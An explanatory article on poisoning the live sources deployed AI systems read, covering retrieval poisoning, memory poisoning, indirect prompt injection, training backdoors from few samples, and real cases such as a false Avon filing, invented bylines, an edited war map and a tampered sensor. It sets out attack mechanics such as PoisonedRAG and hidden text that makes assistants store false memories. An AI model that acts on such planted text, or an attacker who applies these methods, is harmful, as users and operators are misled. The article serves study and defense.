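# Data poisoning of the live sources that deployed AI systems read, including manipulated news feeds

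## What deployed AI systems read, and how poisoning it differs from poisoning training

Deployed AI systems rely on live data sources as well as their training. A live data source is anything a deployed system reads in order to act, such as web search results, news feeds, company filings, maps and sensor readings. The system's answers, forecasts, trades and alarms depend on this data, so someone who corrupts a source can change the output without breaking into the system. Researchers call this data poisoning, a name they also use for an older attack in which an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from. The shared name causes confusion because, unlike poisoning the training data, corrupting a live source leaves the model unchanged.

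### One false headline, step by step

In this hypothetical case, a relief agency runs a monitor that watches for violence near a port that handles its food shipments. At 6:05 one morning, an intruder breaks into a small local news site's publishing account and posts a false report that an explosion has closed the grain terminal. Five minutes later, the agency's collection program, which checks several hundred feeds, copies the report, splits it into passages and stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together.

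At 6:15 the monitor runs its standing question, which is whether anything in the past hour has threatened shipments through the port. The collection is far too large to give to a language model whole, so the software searches it for the five passages that best match the question. This step is called retrieval, and having a language model answer from the retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The false report matches the question very well, so it is among the five. The software puts the five passages, the question and some fixed instructions into the context, which is the text given to the model when it produces one answer. The model returns a short summary with a severity rating of "high", and the software then pages the duty officer and holds two ships outside the harbor.

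Every component here worked as its designers intended. The model's training data stopped at its knowledge cutoff, months earlier, so nothing it learned in training could contradict news ten minutes old. News about the port at dawn is also a data void, a subject on which so little is published that a few pages can dominate the search results. A careful analyst would want corroboration, which is support from independent sources. Two sites that had merely copied the first report would not provide it. She might also ask for provenance, a checkable record of who published an item, when, and whether anyone altered it. Provenance would have been of limited help here, because the report really did come from the site's own account.

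Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide much the same path into six stages, from external sources to the delivered response, and stress that the attacker need not touch the model or the user's prompt. Of the 64 papers they count as mainly about attacks, 42 study attacks made before retrieval, by planting content in what the system will search. Only 4 of the 56 papers mainly about defenses cover defenses at that point. The rest cover later defenses, such as passage filtering, which removes retrieved passages judged false before the model answers. Another, partitioned retrieval, generates separate answers from disjoint parts of a collection and then combines them, so that one false item can affect only one of the separate answers.

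Experiments on these attacks report several rates that are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester plants the port report in 100 runs, it reaches the model's context in 80, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 60. Exposure, the share of runs in which the report reaches the context, is 80 percent. The attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attack changes the output in the way the study counts as success, is 60 percent. The report therefore produced an alarm in three quarters of the runs where it reached the context. Studies of forecasting also use a reversal rate, which is the share of forecasts opposing the attacker's direction that move to the attacker's side. If 40 forecasts put the chance of a port closure below one half, and 10 of those rise above it after the planting, the reversal rate is 25 percent.

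### Changing the input and changing the model

A deployed AI system can be written as y = f(x; θ), where y is the output and x is everything the system reads to produce it, including the question, the instructions and the retrieved passages. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, are θ (theta). Deployment-time poisoning corrupts the data a finished model reads in use, so it changes x but not θ. Training-time poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, which changes θ and can therefore change y even when nobody has tampered with x.

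A toy monitor illustrates the difference. It counts the outlets that reported an attack in the past hour and raises an alarm when that count, x, is at least θ. Training sets θ halfway between the average count in quiet hours and the average count in crisis hours. The training data contain three quiet hours with counts of 0, 1 and 2, which average 1, and several crisis hours with an average count of 5, so θ = 3.

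In an example of deployment-time poisoning, two outlets carry a mistaken rumor in the same hour, so x = 2 and the alarm stays off. An attacker then plants one more report, which raises x to 3 and sets off the alarm. Once an editor takes the planted report down, x returns to 2 and the monitor behaves as before.

In training-time poisoning, the attacker instead adds three false records to the training data, each describing a "quiet" hour with 9 reports. The quiet hours now have 0, 1, 2, 9, 9 and 9 reports, their average rises to 5, and training sets θ = 5. Months later, a real attack produces 4 reports. The poisoned monitor raises no alarm, though the clean one would have. All 4 reports are true, so checking the news feed would reveal nothing wrong.

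Two other attacks work through x. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions to the model in material it will read, such as a line on a web page telling it to ignore its task and send data elsewhere. The invented port report was instead a false-content attack, which plants false information for a system to treat as evidence, and it contained no instructions. An attacker can also make adversarial changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice but push it across the model's decision boundary. For example, a detector might add up 1,000 sensor readings, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker raises every reading that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every reading that has a negative weight by 0.1, the total rises by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. That may be enough to change the result, though no single reading looks odd.

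| | Training-time poisoning | Deployment-time poisoning with false content | Indirect prompt injection | Small adversarial changes to an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the attack happens | Before release, or during a later update | While the system is in use | While the system is in use | While the system is in use |
| Access it needs | A way into the training data | A way to publish in, or alter, a source the system reads | A way to put text where the model will read it | Control of the particular input, and usually queries to the model or knowledge of it |
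| How fast it works | After the next training run, often months later | As soon as the system collects and retrieves the item, often within hours | As soon as the model reads the text | At once |
| How long it lasts | As long as the model stays in use, unless later training weakens it | As long as the item stays retrievable, or longer if the system stores it | As long as the text stays retrievable, or longer if the system stores it | As long as the altered input is in front of the model |
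| Whom it affects | Every user of the model, or only those whose input contains a trigger | Anyone whose system reads the source on that subject | Anyone whose system reads the text | Those who rely on that one input |
| How to undo it | Retrain or replace the model | Correct or delete the item and every stored copy, then rerun the outputs built on it | The same, and reverse any actions the model took | Discard the input; retrain the model to resist similar changes |

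### How little poison training needs

Large models learn from hundreds of billions of words, which would seem to make them hard to poison with a few bad pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether this is so. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, which is a behavior that stays hidden until a trigger appears. In this case, the model would write normally until it saw the phrase, then produce gibberish.

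The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text, and the same was true when the researchers fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset).

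Making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor that does so survives the safety training that developers apply before release. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language. In its own account of the study, Anthropic argues that getting a chosen page into a developer's training set is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of pages needed, since an attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could simply make it longer.

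Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model responded in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no such effect, so the longer training does not explain the result.

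Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. In the poisoned lists the name and the number task always appear together, so training cannot separate their effects, and it takes less adjustment to tie the German to the task. Clean lists show the task without the name and without the teacher's German leaning. That contrast shifts the association to the name. In their simple regression model the share of the trait that the student shows is

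L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and a and c express how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples (q = 1) raises it to about 0.76. More clean data than that barely helps, because L approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This would fit what Souly and colleagues saw, since all their models read clean text in abundance, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism is at work in both.

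An auditor who tests a suspect batch of data by itself can find it harmless and miss a backdoor. So far the evidence comes from two small language models and a tiny image classifier, all fine-tuned on data the researchers built. Clarke and colleagues have not tested for the effect when training a model from scratch.

### Where the NIST taxonomy puts a false headline

Many security teams name these attacks using a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, defines poisoning attacks as those that interfere with a model during training. Data poisoning has the identifier NISTAML.013. Two narrower categories are targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), which changes the output for a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), which ties a behavior to a trigger. Attacks on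 deployed models include evasion (NISTAML.022), which makes small adversarial changes to an input, and indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), which delivers instructions through outside material.

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. One of these capabilities, "resource control", is the ability to modify documents or web pages that a generative model will take in at runtime. The intruder at the news site has exactly this ability. But Vassilev and colleagues connect resource control only to indirect prompt injection. They also list "knowledge base poisoning", which corrupts the collection a RAG system searches while in use, as a technique of indirect prompt injection, although this use of "poisoning" doesn't fit their own definition. A false report that contains no instructions therefore has no category of its own.

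This classification affects defense. Vassilev and colleagues attribute prompt injection to a design flaw in language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. Several of the remedies they list therefore target instructions, such as stripping them from third-party text or training a model to disregard them. The port report contains no instructions, so those remedies would not stop it. A team that installs them and considers indirect prompt injection handled may still be vulnerable to false reports. The taxonomy works better for recording damage. Its "integrity violation" fits a false alarm, and its "availability breakdown" fits planted material that keeps a system from answering.

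### Cases that blur the line

Separating x from θ assumes that training ends before use begins, but a model that keeps learning updates its parameters from the inputs it receives in use. The real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involve such models. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it from its conversations. Users taught it to misbehave, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favor. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family until the system mislabeled that family.

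Feedback buttons could give attackers a slower way to poison a model. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how outsiders could coax biased answers from a chatbot and give them "thumbs up" ratings, shifting the model a little with each update if its developer trains on such ratings. Some experimental systems update their parameters during a conversation, and for these *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) demonstrates an attack that needs only ordinary chat messages. Poisoning also seems to do more damage when a model learns tasks in sequence. In the experiments of *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), models that learned one task after another, without keeping old examples, were harmed more than models that learned everything together, and their performance fell most on the tasks they had learned before the poisoning.

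Memory blurs the distinction between deployment-time and training-time poisoning in another way. Many assistants and agents (programs in which a model uses tools to act) save notes between sessions and retrieve them later. Poisoning these notes is deployment-time poisoning because the model's parameters stay fixed, but the effect can outlast the document that caused it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes the process with two equations. When the assistant handles an input U, its memory M grows to M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), where W(U, M) is what the system saves. In a later session, it answers a new input U′ with y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)), where R retrieves old notes and G generates the reply. If U contained a poisoned document, R can retrieve the note it left in M′ even though the document itself is no longer in the input.

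In these tests, a user asked the assistant to process a document containing hidden text designed to make the assistant save a false "fact" about that user. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of 200 trials with memories meant to steer later actions, so vulnerability varies widely between models. The full attack, from document to saved note to changed behavior in a later conversation, succeeded in 41 to 74 percent of the conversational tests that used a separate memory manager. The attack starts as an injection, because it needs instructions to get the note written, but the saved note can be an ordinary false statement.

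Removing the poison takes more than deleting one entry. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted a single poisoned tool result in sequences of up to 60 tasks and tracked it through five memory systems, all of which proved vulnerable. They distinguish persistence, where the original entry keeps coming back, from propagation, where the poison spreads into other entries. An agent might retrieve the bad note, act on it, and then save a record of its action that also carries the poison. The system can't easily tell such notes from good ones because, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents retrieve long-term entries without verifying where they came from.

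A backdoor attack can also combine the two kinds of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attacker needs some control over both the training data, to implant the behavior, and the later input, to supply the trigger. A retrieved page could supply that trigger. Anthropic gives the example of a website that embeds the trigger phrase, so that a backdoored model outputs gibberish whenever it retrieves content from that site.

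The most common mixed case is probably an ordinary web page. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (February 2026) quoted a journalist who had published a page ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, though Claude did not. The chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page rather than learning the claim in training, as the post's title suggests, because developers do not retrain and release a model overnight. But Anthropic notes that anything someone puts online might eventually end up in a model's training data, so a page that entered the input x in February could also help set the parameters θ of a model released the following year. Deleting the page would stop chatbots from retrieving it but would not remove a copy that a developer's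 crawler had already saved.

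## How false data gets into a trusted source

The journalist with the hot-dog championship needed only his own web page, but a false statement is more likely to be believed when it appears in a source that people and programs already trust, such as an official database, a newspaper, a specialist's map or a government thermometer. Attackers get false data into such sources in four main ways. They publish through a channel open to outsiders, alter a reference work, tamper with an instrument, or pressure a person whose account others rely on.

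The cases that follow come from finance, propaganda and betting. The betting cases involved settlement rules rather than AI models. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, names in advance the source that will settle each bet and pays out according to what that source shows. An AI system that reads the same source, such as a map or thermometer, would take in the same false data.

### A false filing in an official database

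Shortly before noon on May 14, 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital filed a document on EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s public database of company filings. In it, the firm claimed to have offered $18.75 a share for the cosmetics company Avon, whose shares were trading at about $6.50. PTG issued no press release and used no other outlet, according to *SEC enables Avon stock scam, and doesn't seem to care* (Primack, 2015). Avon's shares rose nearly 15 percent before the New York Stock Exchange halted trading. About an hour and a half after the filing, Avon announced that it had received no offer and could not verify that PTG existed.

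The false bid for Avon reached the SEC's EDGAR system without a break-in. Avon's own filings require confidential codes and a password that belong to Avon, but anyone else, such as a genuine bidder, needs only their own EDGAR login to file a document that appears under Avon's name. Primack reported that the SEC did not verify those logins. PTG gained its access on the day it filed, according to the SEC's complaint, which Courthouse News summarized. The attack therefore required little more than a login and a few pages of text, some of it apparently copied, since the document twice called the buyer "TPG Capital". The phone numbers and addresses given for PTG's law firm were also false. A careful reader could have found these errors in a few minutes, but Avon's share price moved before they were caught.

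The next day, the false filing was still the first thing a visitor to the SEC's site would see when searching for Avon. A similar false filing from 2012, about the Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory, was still there three years later. Under the SEC's rules, only the filer could ask for a document to be removed. An SEC spokesman told Primack that about 4,000 filings arrived each day and became public automatically, and he described the database as "a repository for what is filed, not what is accurate." A program that collected Avon's filings a month later could have found the offer but not Avon's denial, because Avon issued the denial as a press release.

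EDGAR did preserve a trail, and the SEC traced the filing to an internet address in Sofia, Bulgaria. It also compared trading around several false announcements to find who had profited from them. Three weeks after the filing, a court froze two brokerage accounts holding about $2 million (SEC, 2015). The SEC alleged that a Bulgarian trader, Nedko Nedev, had made about $5,000 in excess profit by selling almost half of one account's Avon position while the price was up.

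The case ended without a trial. In March 2020, according to SEC (2020), the court entered a default judgment against Nedev because he had not contested the case, and ordered him to pay a $470,000 penalty. If the SEC's figures are right, the penalty was more than 90 times his gain from Avon. Two trading companies settled for combined penalties of $1 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC dropped PTG from the case because it was fictitious. Nedev also faced a criminal indictment over the same conduct.

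### Invented journalists in real publications

Unlike EDGAR, most newspapers have editors whom a false article must get past. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, originating in Iran, whose users had invented seven Western journalists and placed articles under their names. OpenAI called the operation "Bogus Bylines". It found almost 100 articles in "roughly a dozen" small and medium-sized outlets, according to passages quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026 and appeared more frequently after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

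The operators controlled no publication, so they needed a believable contributor with a suitable article. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how they used ChatGPT to adapt drafts to each outlet's submission rules and to write the covering email. Several of the invented writers had social media profiles, so an editor who searched for a name could find a biography, earlier articles and accounts that seemed to confirm one another but all came from the same people.

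One column reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organization that had sent the paper material for years. The column, by "Ervin B. Hoskins", was about the cost of the war with Iran. The publisher, David Adlerstein, thought it suited his readers and did not check who Hoskins was, because he knew PeaceVoice. He usually passed over the organization's columns in his conservative county, but this one struck him as thoughtful and not as a sharp attack on President Trump, according to Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian account of the Washington Post's reporting. Adlerstein judged the argument himself but relied on PeaceVoice for the author's identity. PeaceVoice said it had known nothing of the deception.

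"Hoskins" also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive US news site, where anyone can publish a post without an editor reviewing it first. Readers can distinguish such a post from the staff's reporting by its "community" label, but a program that judges an article by its web domain may miss the difference.

Mina points out that the columns could contain legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while their fabricated bylines concealed who had prepared them. The false data was mainly about the columns' origin. It would do most harm to a reader, human or machine, who judges a view by how many people hold it, because seven bylines in a dozen outlets look like seven independent commentators. Checking each factual claim in the columns would not correct that mistake.

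The labor involved used to be a barrier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would accept. The method is older than chatbots. The Jerusalem Post noted OpenAI's comparison with "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a Russian campaign in 2017. OpenAI rated the Iranian operation's impact four on a six-point scale because it had placed content in mainstream outlets. One of those outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, though a follower count doesn't show how many people read the columns.

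About 15 months passed before the earliest article was exposed. NPR found the Daily Kos posts still up on the day OpenAI published its findings, although several publications later removed material. The clues were outside the articles. X's public account information showed that its Hoskins account had connected through an app for West Asia, and Instagram's listed its Hoskins account as being in Iran. OpenAI could also see the drafts and instructions in its own logs, which editors could not. It judged the activity consistent with a commercial firm working for hire but could not identify who ran it. The label "Iranian" therefore refers to where the accounts originated, and it has not been established that the government gave the orders.

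Some attackers bypass editors by hijacking a news organization's account, as hackers did with the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, or by setting up a fake local news site.

### An unauthorized edit to a war map

The Institute for the Study of War, a research organization in Washington, maintains an interactive map of the front line in Ukraine. Many people rely on the map because few can check the front line themselves. Polymarket used it to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the city of Myrnohrad by the middle of November 2025. On November 15, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. The advance disappeared from the map after the bet resolved.

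ISW confirmed part of this in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), issued on November 17. It apologized for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and said that the edit was gone before normal work began on November 16 and had not affected any of its assessments. It did not say who made the edit or why, or mention betting. The suspicion that someone changed the map to win money therefore rests on timing, and the published times conflict. 404 Media reports that the map showed the city as captured just before 10:48 UTC (5:48 a.m. in Washington) on November 15, but ISW dates the edit to the following night. If both dates are correct, the edit ISW describes came too late to have settled the bet, so one of them is probably wrong.

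The attacker needs permission to edit the map, either as a member of staff or with someone else's login. ISW has not said which it was. That access is much harder to get than an EDGAR account, but a single edit then reaches everyone who relies on the map and appears to be the work of the institute's analysts. According to ISW, the false advance stayed up for one night at most. The institute could evidently tell approved edits from unapproved ones, and anyone who saved the map while the false advance was showing would have a copy of it.

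A program can copy false data even if the data is online for only a few hours. Suppose a program copies a page every T minutes and a false version stays up for d minutes, starting at a random moment. The chance that the program copies the false version is d/T, or 1 if d is larger than T. If the false version is up for 12 minutes, a program that checks hourly would copy it one time in five, and one that checks every 5 minutes would copy it every time. ISW explained the false edit to its map in a separate statement a day after the edit was gone, so a program that had copied the false version and read only the map would have received no notice of the error.

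Polymarket was also using the map for a purpose ISW had not designed it for. ISW explained that the map does not show battlefield changes in real time and that its staff may revise any adjustment made during the working day. It has since begun putting a note on the map during editing and replacing it with another once the day's changes are final. These notes should stop people from mistaking a draft for a finished assessment, but they would do less against another intruder, because a map altered overnight would still carry the "final" note.

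### A temperature spike at a Paris airport

Instrument readings can be manipulated, although they can seem safer than reports because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. A thermometer measures the air immediately around it, so someone who can reach it may be able to change the reading by heating or cooling that air.

On April 6, 2026, a Météo-France temperature sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, while other sources showed different figures. Polymarket reportedly settled its Paris temperature bets on that single sensor. One user who had bet heavily on a reading above 21°C, when the general expectation was 18°C, made almost €30,000, according to Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*. A second spike followed on April 15, according to DL News, or April 19, according to Mealha. Betting on each of the two days was more than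 double the usual volume for Paris temperature bets that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

Météo-France, the national weather agency, sent technicians to inspect the station and analyzed the sensor's data. It then filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging that someone had tampered with an automated data processing system. DL News quoted the agency as citing "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", which suggests that the agency had evidence beyond the unusual temperature readings, but the agency did not explain what it had found. A popular online rumor that someone used a hair dryer is unverified.

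In late April 2026, police were investigating a complaint, and police and court officials would not discuss the case. Météo-France's allegation of deliberate tampering is supported by its own inspection, but no court ruling has been reported. The winning bets are suspicious but do not show that the person who placed them touched the sensor.

If the allegation is right, physical access to the sensor and a source of heat might have been enough, and the attacker needed no password or knowledge of computers. The bet was also easier to manipulate because it depended on the day's highest reading, which a brief spike can push over a threshold. An error of 4°C that lasted half an hour could raise the maximum by the full 4°C, but it would raise the day's average by only 4 × 30/1,440, or about 0.08°C. Warning systems that respond to a single extreme reading have the same weakness, but designers often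 choose extremes for good reason, since a flood alarm that waited for the daily average would be useless.

Heat dissipates within minutes, but the reading stays in the record until someone flags it. Signs of tampering can include a minute-by-minute log that shows a rise and fall too abrupt for ordinary weather, no matching rise at nearby stations, and marks on the instrument. Polymarket moved its later Paris bets to another station but left the disputed payouts in place, so this evidence did not help the people who had lost.

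### Threats and deception aimed at people

Much of what AI systems read about wars and disasters begins with one person's account, so reporters are live data sources too. In March 2026, people threatened Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at the *Times of Israel*, to get him to change a report that affected a Polymarket bet, but he left it unchanged.

Threatening a reporter takes no technical access and almost no money or effort. It is riskier for the attacker, because the target can publish the messages or give them to the police as evidence. Had the threats worked, the false version would have been very hard to detect. It would have appeared on the newspaper's own site as an ordinary correction under the reporter's real name, and it would have passed every provenance check. It could have stayed up indefinitely, since the newspaper would have had no reason to take it down. Reporters who give in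 have good reason to keep quiet, so one known refusal is little evidence of how often such threats succeed.

Deceiving people is less risky for an attacker than threatening them. The October 2026 OpenAI report also covered a Russian operation that ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's evidence indicated that the center's local employees did not know they were working for a Russian group, and they seem to have produced most of its original content. An outsider who looked into the center would have found real researchers conducting interviews.

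In Peru, the same operatives claimed to have caused an event that journalists then reported. In internal memos, which NPR described based on OpenAI's findings, they said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event at a school. After a Polish news report on the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

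OpenAI found that these operatives also took credit for events they had not caused, so their memos are weak evidence of what they achieved. The published reports confirm the event but not who was behind it. If the operatives' account is true, a second reporter sent to the school would have confirmed that the event happened, and so lent credibility to the misleading claim that Peruvian educators had organized it on their own initiative.

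### Why relying on one source invites tampering

Three of these cases involve Polymarket, and the connection is more than coincidence. When a bet depends on one named source, anyone who can change that source can collect the winnings. Let G be the amount an attacker stands to win, q the chance that the false value stands until the bet pays, and C the cost of the attack, including the expected punishment. For someone who cares only about money, the attack is worthwhile when

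qG > C.

Suppose the prize is $30,000 and the attack works half the time. The attacker could then justify spending up to $15,000, far more than it costs to warm a thermometer. Doubling the prize would double that limit without making the thermometer more expensive to heat. A source that was safe because nobody had much reason to corrupt it can therefore become a target even if the source itself doesn't change. Météo-France did not choose to have people bet on its sensor, and neither ISW nor Fabian agreed to referee bets.

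The inequality also explains why a quick correction may not deter anyone. If a payout is final, the false value only has to last until settlement. In Paris, the winners kept their money even after the agency filed its complaint. The Avon scheme had a similar deadline, because the seller had to find buyers before Avon denied the offer. The deterrent in that case was C, the penalty for getting caught, which had no effect on anyone who expected to escape.

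The same incentive arises wherever an AI system acts on one source and somebody can profit from the action. If a grain trader knew that the relief agency's monitor held ships whenever a single local news site reported an explosion, the trader could profit by planting that report, even if no person believed it. This is an inference from the betting cases, which show that people will try to manipulate a source for money when it decides an outcome. Those cases do not show how often people have done this to mislead an AI system.

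| Entry route | Authority it borrows | What the attacker must control | How long the false data lasts | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing in an open database (Avon) | The regulator's website and the target company's name | A filing account | Indefinitely, if nobody removes it | Account records, internet address, trades |
| Placing articles under invented names (Bogus Bylines) | The publication's reputation, and that of any trusted supplier | A believable identity and a publishable article | Months or longer | Account locations, chatbot logs, repeated bylines |
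| Editing a reference (ISW map) | The judgment of specialists | Permission to edit, or a stolen login | Hours in this case, longer in saved copies | Edit records, saved versions |
| Tampering with an instrument (alleged in Paris) | Physical measurement by a national agency | The instrument or the air around it | Minutes at the sensor, longer in the record | Abrupt readings, disagreement with other stations, physical marks |
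| Threatening a reporter (Fabian, unsuccessful) | First-hand reporting and a real byline | Leverage over one person | Indefinitely, had it worked | The threats themselves, if the target reveals them |

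## How a false document reaches the model

A false report on a trusted site can affect an AI system only if the system's software selects it for the model to read. A web search engine covers billions of pages, but a model usually reads only a handful before it answers. Most false pages are never selected, so an attacker first has to get the page into that handful and then make it convincing.

### From a question to the top few passages

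Retrieval starts with a query. A simple system uses the user's question unchanged, while an agent writes its own queries and may run dozens for one task. The software scores the candidate documents against the query, keeps the k best (the "top k") and copies them into the context. A document ranked just below the cutoff isn't copied, so it has no influence on the answer.

The oldest way to score documents is to match words. The most common formula, BM25, gives a passage points for each query word it contains, with more points for rare words and fewer for long passages. With a typical setting, a word that appears f times in a passage of average length gets f/(f + 1.2) of its maximum points, which is 45 percent for one mention and 81 percent for five. Repeating a keyword therefore adds little after the first few mentions. Word matching also misses paraphrases, such as a passage about a "blast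 at the silos" when the query is about an "explosion at the grain terminal".

Comparing embeddings can catch that paraphrase, since the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q and d are the embeddings of the query and the document, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. For the tiny embeddings q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

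Many systems combine the two methods. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a test environment made of artificial websites, uses BM25 together with embeddings and gives the agent the titles, snippets and domains of the ten best results. The agent receives the full text only of articles it opens. A false claim in a title or snippet can therefore enter the context even if the agent never opens the page.

Some systems add reranking, in which a slower model reads the query together with each leading candidate and scores the candidates again. This is more accurate than the first search, which relies on document embeddings computed before the query arrived. But a reranker usually scores only relevance, so a false report on the right subject can still score highly.

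Suppose the relief agency's monitor searches for threats to grain shipments through the port and keeps only three passages. The scores here are invented.

| Passage | Cosine similarity | Rank without the false report | Rank with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report that an explosion closed the grain terminal | 0.86 | – | 1 |
| Union notice of a strike vote next week | 0.78 | 1 | 2 |
| Notice that dredging will narrow the channel | 0.74 | 2 | 3 |
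| Harbor log showing all terminals open this morning | 0.71 | 3 | 4 |
| Magazine article on the port's history | 0.48 | 4 | 5 |

The false report ranks first and pushes the harbor log out of the context, so the model reads a false claim without the only passage that contradicts it. The log scores lower because a routine record that nothing has happened doesn't much resemble a question about threats. Keeping four passages would have included the log, but keeping more passages also leaves room for more false reports.

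### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what a planted text has to achieve. Under their retrieval condition, the text must be among the top k for the attacker's chosen question. Under their generation condition, the text must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. In symbols, a planted text P aimed at question Q and answer R needs

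P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ) and LLM(Q, P) = R,

where D is the genuine collection, Γ is the set of planted texts, and E gives the k passages retrieved. The second condition supposes that the model reads P by itself. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that works alone is more likely to work in company.

A planted text must meet both conditions. Texts that the researchers planted merely repeating the question filled the context, but the model gave the false answer they wanted to only 3 percent of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Planted texts that stated the false answer, with nothing added to help retrieval, made up about half of the retrieved passages and succeeded for 69 percent of the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the same kind of text succeeded every time. A false statement on the right subject can therefore meet both conditions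 without any special construction. This matters for fake news because its writers may not have an AI system in mind.

PoisonedRAG built each planted text from two parts, one to get the text retrieved and one to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues tested it on three collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, with 100 questions for each. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack success rates were 97, 99 and 91 percent, respectively. The simulated attacker knew the exact question and could add texts to the collection, but couldn't read the collection or query the model or the retriever.

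Five texts were planted among millions, but the model read only five retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, about 96 percent of those passages were planted, so the model had almost nothing true to weigh against them. The experiment is good evidence that a large collection gives little protection against text written for a known question, but much weaker evidence about what a model does when true and false passages arrive together. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, still used the same design, with five planted documents and five retrieved ones, to test their poison detector.

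### What later attacks changed

Other researchers cut the number of planted documents to one, which leaves genuine passages in the context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) took this approach. Chang, Li and colleagues did too in *One Shot Dominance*, and they also wanted an attack that worked on complex questions. In *ToxicRAG* (September 2026), Lu, Li and colleagues presented the false answer as a recent correction to the accepted one. Across three question sets and four small models, their attack succeeded for 61 to 91 percent of questions, compared with 22 to 46 percent for PoisonedRAG when they limited it to one document.

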